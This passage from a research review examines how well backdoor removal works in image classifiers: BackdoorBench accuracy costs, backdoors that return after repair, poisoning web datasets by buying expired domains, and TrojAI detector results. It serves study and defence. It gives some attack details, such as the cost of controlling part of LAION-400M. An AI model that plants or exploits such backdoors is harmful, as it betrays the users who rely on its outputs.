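| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
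| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

All seven defences reduced the twin's accuracy, and three reduced it more than they reduced the backdoored model's. On average, accuracy fell by 2.34 points for backdoored models and 1.98 points for twins.

The difference of 0.36 points is not a clear measure of the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor, because the backdoored models started about two points lower than their twins and so had less accuracy to lose. After the defence, the backdoored models were 2.42 points less accurate than the twins. Xu and colleagues report both figures and don't claim that either is the true loss from removal.

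The twin's drop in accuracy matters most to an ordinary user, whose model probably has no backdoor. If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor like this one, applying I-BAU to every downloaded model would lower accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, mostly in models that needed no repair. Fine-tuning would lower it by 0.14 points.

BackdoorBench also chooses how many neurons ANP deletes by measuring the real trigger's ASR, which no defender has. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a defender could follow, ANP's damage to the twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

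A detector can avoid unnecessary repairs, but each false alarm leads to a repair that damages a clean model. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 experiments with their own code, Xu and colleagues found that a Neural Cleanse repair lowered the accuracy of backdoored models by 0.78 points on average, and that forcing the same repair on models without a backdoor lowered it by 3.40 points. They suggest that a backdoored model has a small, real trigger to unlearn, while in a clean model the search produces a large pattern that is not a real trigger, and unlearning that pattern does more damage.

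### How the clean set changes the result

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of clean images, using ten backdoored models and ten without a backdoor. They count a removal as successful if the ASR is at most 5%. For two of the Fine-Pruning entries, one run did not finish.

| Clean images | Fine-Pruning: loss without a backdoor | Fine-Pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: loss without a backdoor | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
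|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 (a gain) | 10 of 10 |

With a small clean set, Fine-Pruning mainly reduced the model's accuracy, while fine-tuning mainly failed to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning with 500 images removed no backdoors, but it would look like the better choice in a paper that reported only the accuracy loss.

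These figures combine the effect of having fewer images with the effect of less training. Each defence made a fixed number of passes through the clean set, so a set one hundredth the size also meant about one hundredth as many training steps after pruning. More passes might recover some accuracy but would also increase the risk of overfitting. The smallest clean set in the experiment had 50 images per class, well above the few-shot range.

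Xu and colleagues also found a mistake in their own code that shows how much the choice of clean images can matter. The code used the same random numbers to pick the attacker's images and the defender's. Each set contained 5% of the training data, so the two sets were identical, and the defender was repairing the model with the images that the attacker had mislabelled, now with correct labels. With independent draws, only about 125 of the 2,500 images would overlap.

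With the mistake fixed, the number of successful removals fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For a version of Fine-Pruning that deletes neurons only in the last convolutional layer, it fell from 18 of 32 to none. The shared images probably helped the defences because the network had learned the wrong label for them, so correcting those labels directly counteracted the backdoor. The mistake didn't affect BackdoorBench, which draws its images separately.

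Evaluations usually focus on BadNets, which hides how poorly some defences work against other attacks. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD in BackdoorBench against four other attacks, including the blended pattern. The defences succeeded in only one of 69 runs, even with 2,500 clean images. Results for the same attack can also depend on the code. After fine-tuning with the same settings, a BadNets patch had an average ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 37% in Xu and colleagues' own experiments.

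### A training schedule that made defences look free

The learning rate sets the size of the steps a network takes in training. It is usually high at first and lower towards the end, so that the network can settle. For most attacks, BackdoorBench lowers it gradually over 100 passes through the data. Xu and colleagues found that for the WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware attacks, the first reduction comes at pass 100, when training is already over. The attacks' inventors had used this schedule for runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the reductions.

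The resulting models are undertrained. A defence that fine-tunes them completes their training, so accuracy rises and removing the backdoor appears to be the cause. To confirm that undertraining was responsible, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and measured the twins' average loss of accuracy across fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD.

| Twin | Learning rate falls | Learning rate never falls |
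|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.78 points lost | 1.84 points gained |
| BadNets | 0.50 points lost | 2.08 points gained |

The gain depended on the learning-rate schedule, whichever attack the model came from. The schedule also affected removal. The three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs with normal training, but in only 15 of 33 when the learning rate never fell. With this faulty schedule, three of the 11 WaNet models had an ASR of only 37% to 75% before any defence, so the attack hadn't worked properly on them.

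Few published conclusions depend on the error. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite the benchmark and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss rely on the undertrained models. One reports that its method improved accuracy by 3.4% against WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code, the method also raised the undertrained twin's accuracy by 2.4 points, but lowered a properly trained twin's by 0.4 points. The ranking of defences against any single attack barely changes, because they all start from the same model. The benchmark's 2022 paper had also made part of the schedule public by listing it for WaNet and Input-Aware. Fine-tuning would help someone who received an undertrained model, but the gain would not come from removing a backdoor.

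### Accuracy lost in single classes

Average accuracy can stay the same while a repaired model gets much worse at recognising one kind of object. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure this by comparing each class before and after the repair. If A_c is the accuracy on class c, the loss for that class is

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

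With C classes of equal size, a drop of δ in one class's accuracy lowers average accuracy by only δ/C. On CIFAR-100, a 50-point drop in one class would lower the average by half a point, and gains in other classes could offset even that.

Song and colleagues gave each repair method a 5% clean set and ran it three times. From each run, they kept the version with the highest average accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. The table shows some of the averages.

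| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR after repair | Change in average accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, Fine-Pruning | 2.2% | 0.0 points | 1.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, ANP | 5.1% | −1.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet, ANP | 2.3% | +2.2 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 25.0 |
| Traffic signs, Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 25.2 |

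D3 repairs a backdoored network by pushing its weights away from their starting values. By the usual measures, it removed the Input-Aware backdoor almost completely and improved the model, but accuracy on one class fell by 25 percentage points.

The class that lost 52 points after ANP was the attacker's target. ANP had therefore lowered the ASR partly by making the network less likely to output that label, whatever the image, much like the classifier that never outputs "truck". But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was never the worst-affected class, and different repair methods usually damaged different classes.

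Some of these losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the largest of 100 drops will tend to look bad even without a systematic effect. A loss of 52 points is far too large to be chance, but a loss of nine or ten points could be. In the main CIFAR experiments, average accuracy rose only with WaNet and Input-Aware, two of the attacks for which BackdoorBench undertrains its models. Undertrained starting models may therefore explain some of the gains that offset the losses here.

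A repair can break correct predictions without changing accuracy within a class. If it causes ten truck images to be misclassified and corrects ten others, accuracy on trucks stays the same. A user who relies on particular predictions would have to compare the original and repaired models image by image. A defender with one clean image per class can't even measure the losses by class, since each class would score either 0% or 100%.

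### Backdoors that return after removal

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this by briefly retraining repaired models on a few poisoned images. If the backdoor returns much faster than a clean model can learn it, the repair did not fully remove it.

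For CIFAR-10, the retraining set had 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. Training lasted five passes. Min and colleagues compared the repaired models with two controls. One had never had a backdoor. The other was a backdoored model fine-tuned on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, which an ordinary defender doesn't have.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over four attacks on a ResNet-18, with a 5% poisoning rate in the original attack. BTI is a repair method that reconstructs the trigger.

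| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |

All five ordinary repairs had looked successful. Across the experiments, ASR rose by an average of about 82 percentage points for ANP and 85 for FST. Large increases were common but not universal; on a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, the ASR of a BadNets patch rose to only 18%.

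An attacker who can retrain the deployed model could simply plant a new backdoor, which is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a realistic attack. Min and colleagues themselves call changing the weights of a repaired model impractical for an attacker. But the experiment still shows that the repairs had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The same few images hardly affected a model that had never had a backdoor, so the high ASR in the repaired models can't come from the new images alone.

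This could matter if the owner later fine-tunes the repaired model on new data and an attacker adds a few poisoned images to that data. The attacker's advantage may be small, though. Min and colleagues used only five poisoned images for BadNets because ten would have significantly raised the ASR of a clean model too, and an attacker who can add five images can often add ten. Min and colleagues also showed that some backdoors can be reactivated without changing the repaired model's weights.

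### Moving further from the backdoored model

To explain why backdoors return so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored model with those of its repaired version:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) was measured for mixes of the backdoored and repaired models, along a line from the backdoored model at t = 0 to the repaired one at t = 1. For ordinary repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mix. For the model repaired with the real trigger, it stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%.

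The backdoored and repaired models both make few errors, but a region of weights with higher loss separates them. Min and colleagues argue that ordinary repairs stop as soon as they have crossed this region, so a little retraining can push the model back across it. Repair with the real trigger moves the model further away from it.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to cover that extra distance without the real trigger. It works as follows:

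1. Use BTI to reconstruct a trigger, and add it to clean images while keeping their correct labels.
2. Make a temporary copy of the current model and move its weights a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model.
3. Work out how that copy's weights should change to classify both the clean and the triggered images correctly.
4. Apply this change to the current model, and repeat.

If θ₀ holds the backdoored weights and θ the current ones, PAM minimises the average loss

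$$\ell\Big(f_{\theta+\rho\,d}(x),\,y\Big)\qquad\text{with}\quad d=\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta\rVert_2}$$

The defence trains on a copy of the network whose weights are shifted towards the backdoored model. The backdoor affects this copy more, so training has more to correct. Ordinary repair corrects little more once the trigger stops working. FT-SAM also trains on a shifted copy, but it shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the training loss.

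In the ResNet-18 test above, the ASR with PAM was 2.2% before retraining and 4.6% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. BTI used the same kind of reconstructed trigger without the extra step, and its ASR returned to 92%. This supports the explanation, because the main difference between the two methods is how far they move the model from its starting point.

PAM did less well on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2% and the average ASR after retraining was 7.5%. Min and colleagues also used a different ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising ρ while clean accuracy stays above a chosen level, such as 92%, but ten images are far too few to check whether it does. PAM also depends on reconstructing a useful trigger, which gets harder as the clean set shrinks.

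## Evidence from deployed systems and practitioners

In every experiment described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. There is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a deployed image classifier. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The programme also tested its detectors on models from public repositories, where anyone can upload trained models, and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system.

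### What the lack of incidents proves

Even if a scan finds no backdoors, a fair number of models could still have them. Suppose a detector that catches 90% of backdoors checks 500 downloaded models and flags none. At 95% confidence, as many as one model in 150 could still have a backdoor. The limit would be higher for new kinds of trigger, which detectors catch less often.

The owner of a backdoored model is also unlikely to notice an attack, because the wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would need the model and the image that triggered it, and many systems don't keep the images they process. A company that found a backdoor might not make it public.

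Attackers may have little reason to use backdoors. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that people carry out an attack only if they expect it to be worth the effort and expense. Someone who wants to get past a face-recognition system may find it easier to steal a password than to poison a training set.

People interfere with the training of real systems in cruder ways. Reese and colleagues describe spammers who gradually shifted Gmail's filter towards accepting their messages, and an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing its code. Neither case involved a hidden trigger in an image classifier.

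### Malicious files and altered models

News stories about "malicious models" often describe model files that run harmful code, rather than backdoored models. Some file formats for trained models can store program instructions as well as weights, and those instructions run when a user opens the file. They might steal passwords or give an intruder control of the computer. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of 100 such models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, and note that these did not rely on hidden triggers.

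A backdoor in a classifier's weights consists of ordinary numbers, so a virus scanner wouldn't find it. A user can block hidden code by accepting only file formats that store nothing but numbers, but the backdoor would pass through unchanged. Counts of malicious files therefore show that criminals use model repositories, but don't measure how many classifiers there have backdoors.

Attackers would have had opportunities to alter model weights. The security company Wiz found flaws in Hugging Face and in SAP's AI service that let its researchers reach other customers' private models or files. Reese and colleagues say such flaws would let an intruder modify models. Other researchers uploaded a tampered language model under a name that resembled a trusted one, to show that users might download it by mistake. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a study of backdoored models on such platforms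 by the security company Trend Micro, also analyses demonstrations.

Models inside phone apps can be backdoored too. *DeepPayload* (2021) describes an attack that inserts a malicious component into a finished model. The trigger worked 93.5% of the time in tests with real-world samples from 30 users, and the model lost at most 1.4% of its accuracy. The study found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, some of them popular or important for security, but doesn't report that anyone had attacked them.

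### Poisoning a dataset through expired websites

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied how an attacker could get poisoned images into a large public dataset. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a new picture at the old address.

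The table shows five of the datasets they examined. The number of images an attacker could control for $1,000 is calculated from the paper's percentages, which are minimums.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Images controlled for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces, 2010) | 60,000 | 6.5% | about 190 | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub (faces, 2014) | 100,000 | 4.5% | about 610 | at least 7 |
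| CC-3M (captioned pictures, 2018) | 3.3 million | 1.0% | about 2,600 | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M (captioned pictures, 2021) | 408 million | 0.7% | about 200,000 | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (captioned pictures, 2022) | 747 million | 1.5% | about 750,000 | at least 5 |

To count downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing pictures, without supplying any themselves. They saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

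An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The Eminence attack described earlier also worked when only 0.01% of the images were poisoned, on much smaller datasets.

An attacker who buys a domain that once hosted pictures in a dataset can replace the pictures but can't change their labels. To teach a network to classify a frog with the trigger as a "truck", the attacker has to buy a domain that once hosted a picture labelled "truck" and put a picture of a frog with the trigger there. The attacker's choice of target label therefore depends on which domains are for sale.

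To test the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model gave a particular picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, so the experiment shows that a buyer's images can influence training but doesn't measure how well a backdoor would work.

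They also looked for signs that someone had already used this method, namely domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one in CC-3M, which belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was weaker because it compared only a numerical summary of each image's content. It could have missed an image that an attacker had replaced with a copy containing a faint trigger.

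Six of the affected datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, which had made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

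Checking hashes also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash. A user who insisted on exact matches would lose two-thirds of the dataset and might turn the check off. Hashes also don't protect against images that an attacker poisoned before the dataset's creators collected them.

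### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some had encountered poisoning or adversarial examples at work, but these were less common than ordinary security problems. Respondents also seemed more worried about threats such as botnets and stolen computing resources than about these attacks. When they considered an attack irrelevant, it was often because the way they used their system made it impossible.

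The survey treats backdoors as a form of poisoning, so a report of poisoning doesn't mean anyone found a hidden trigger. Only 29% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and the others might not have recognised one. The sample may also overstate interest in the subject, because some people declined to take part, saying they knew too little about it or that it wasn't relevant to them.

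Grosse and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar findings. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that poisoning was their greatest concern among attacks on machine learning. Bieringer and colleagues found evidence of rudimentary attacks in 15 interviews. Boenisch and colleagues found generally low security awareness among 83 practitioners.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their training data, models and inputs. They concluded that backdoor attacks are relevant in practice, but that researchers assume attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. They give the example of a company where an outsider can access 1% of the data. That outsider could not poison 5% or 10% of the data, the rates used in many of the removal experiments above, but could carry out an attack that needs only 0.01%.

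Tests that use heavy poisoning can make backdoors look easier to remove than they would be for a real victim, as the BackdoorBench results suggested.

The criticism applies mainly to attackers outside the company. The survey asked about access by third parties, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may be exposed in other ways. A contractor who trains the whole model can poison as many images as they like. Both surveys also relied on what people said about their systems, without testing the models.

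### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI is a better test of how well detectors work on models their developers haven't seen. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020 to develop post-training defences. In each round, research teams used example models labelled as backdoored or clean to build a detector. They submitted it as software, and NIST ran it on hidden models without their help. Over the programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models for images, text, malware detection and other tasks, about half of them with backdoors.

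The early image rounds used artificial pictures that combined a traffic sign, a street scene and a trigger such as a red polygon. A model could have up to four triggers, some of which worked only on one kind of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. The table gives the AUC for trigger reconstruction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Image round | Example models supplied | Best AUC | Lowest AUC reported |
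|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 0.91 | one result only |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 0.86 | one result only |

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can still miss many backdoors and raise many false alarms. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would catch about 60% of backdoored ones. Among 1,000 downloaded models, ten of them backdoored, the detector would find about six and wrongly flag about 50.

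The teams also had 1,000 similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which most defenders lack. Someone with one suspect classifier and ten photographs would need a great deal of data to train that many. Later rounds supplied far fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted their methods to work with little data, but still call this area under-explored.

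Detectors often failed on models from other rounds. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors worked on more rounds as the programme went on. Detectors were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which a buyer may not know.

Some teams analysed only the weights, which requires no images. They calculated statistics such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights and trained a program to recognise suspicious values. This was fast but became less reliable as models grew. In a 2023 round on object-detection networks, weight analysis had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.93 for trigger reconstruction.

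Clean models caused many false alarms. Some had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and say that distinguishing them from deliberate backdoors is a problem for future research.

### Removal in TrojAI

The programme later added rounds on removing backdoors or blocking their effects. It scored them with a measure called fidelity:

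$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Fidelity multiplies its two parts, so it penalises a defence that ruins the model. If the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero but accuracy falls from 93% to 10%, fidelity is 0.11. BackdoorBench's rating, which adds the two changes, is 0.59 for the same defence.

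A team from the research institute SRI had one of the best results on images. Its method adds a second network without changing the suspect model's weights. For each incoming image, this network compares the activity inside the classifier with the activity that clean reference images produce. It either rejects the image or corrects the activity so that the classifier gives the right label.

| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoor-free models |
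|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| SRI, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| SRI, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

These results used 300 reference images, but the version that rejects pictures was nearly as accurate with ten. It made the right decision 81% of the time with one reference image, 87% with ten, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for defence with few clean images.

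However, SRI had first trained the second network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures for each. So although the method uses few reference images, it depends on a large amount of earlier data, including known triggers. It might do much worse against a trigger unlike those it was trained on. The backdoor also stays in the classifier and would work again if someone ran the classifier without the second network.

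The choice of reference images also mattered. In a separate test of the version that corrects activity, the attack success rate was 18% with 300 suitable images, 26% when five of the 300 were poisoned, and 29% with images from a different source. The images from a different source also lowered clean accuracy on backdoored models from 97% to 90%.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. They recommend a combination of testing the model, checking where it came from, filtering incoming data, ordinary computer security and continued monitoring.

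### Safeguards outside the model

Several of these measures need no clean images. A provenance record lists where the training data came from, who trained the model, and which code and settings they used. It can help a buyer avoid unknown suppliers, and if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the record shows which models were trained on it. But a supplier can falsify the record, or may list a web dataset without knowing that someone has replaced some of its images.

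Signing a model's weights lets buyers detect tampering after training. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature. If the buyer knows whose signature to expect, this check would detect weights that an intruder altered on a repository, or a tampered copy uploaded under a similar name. It doesn't verify how the supplier trained the model, and a malicious supplier can sign a backdoored one.

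A buyer can also compare the network's structure with the published design, which Reese and colleagues consider fairly straightforward. This should reveal an added component that detects triggers, but it can't reveal a backdoor that exists only in the values of the weights.

Companies that train their own models can make tampering harder for employees. Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones, removing unauthorised changes, and gives each person access only to what their job requires. These controls don't stop an employee whose job includes choosing the training images.

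A defender with only a small clean set doesn't have enough trustworthy images for trusted retraining, which replaces the suspect model with a new one. Adding images from the web brings back the risk of poisoning, because nobody can check every image in such a large dataset. Adapting a general-purpose model takes fewer images but requires trusting whoever trained it.

Buyers may have to ask for these safeguards themselves. The taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST gives suppliers and customers common terms for attacks and mitigations, but NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. A customer could require provenance records or signed weights in the contract, much as the user described by Gu and colleagues sets a minimum accuracy. Where privacy rules allow, the customer could also keep the images the classifier processes, so that an investigator could look for a trigger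 after a suspicious mistake.
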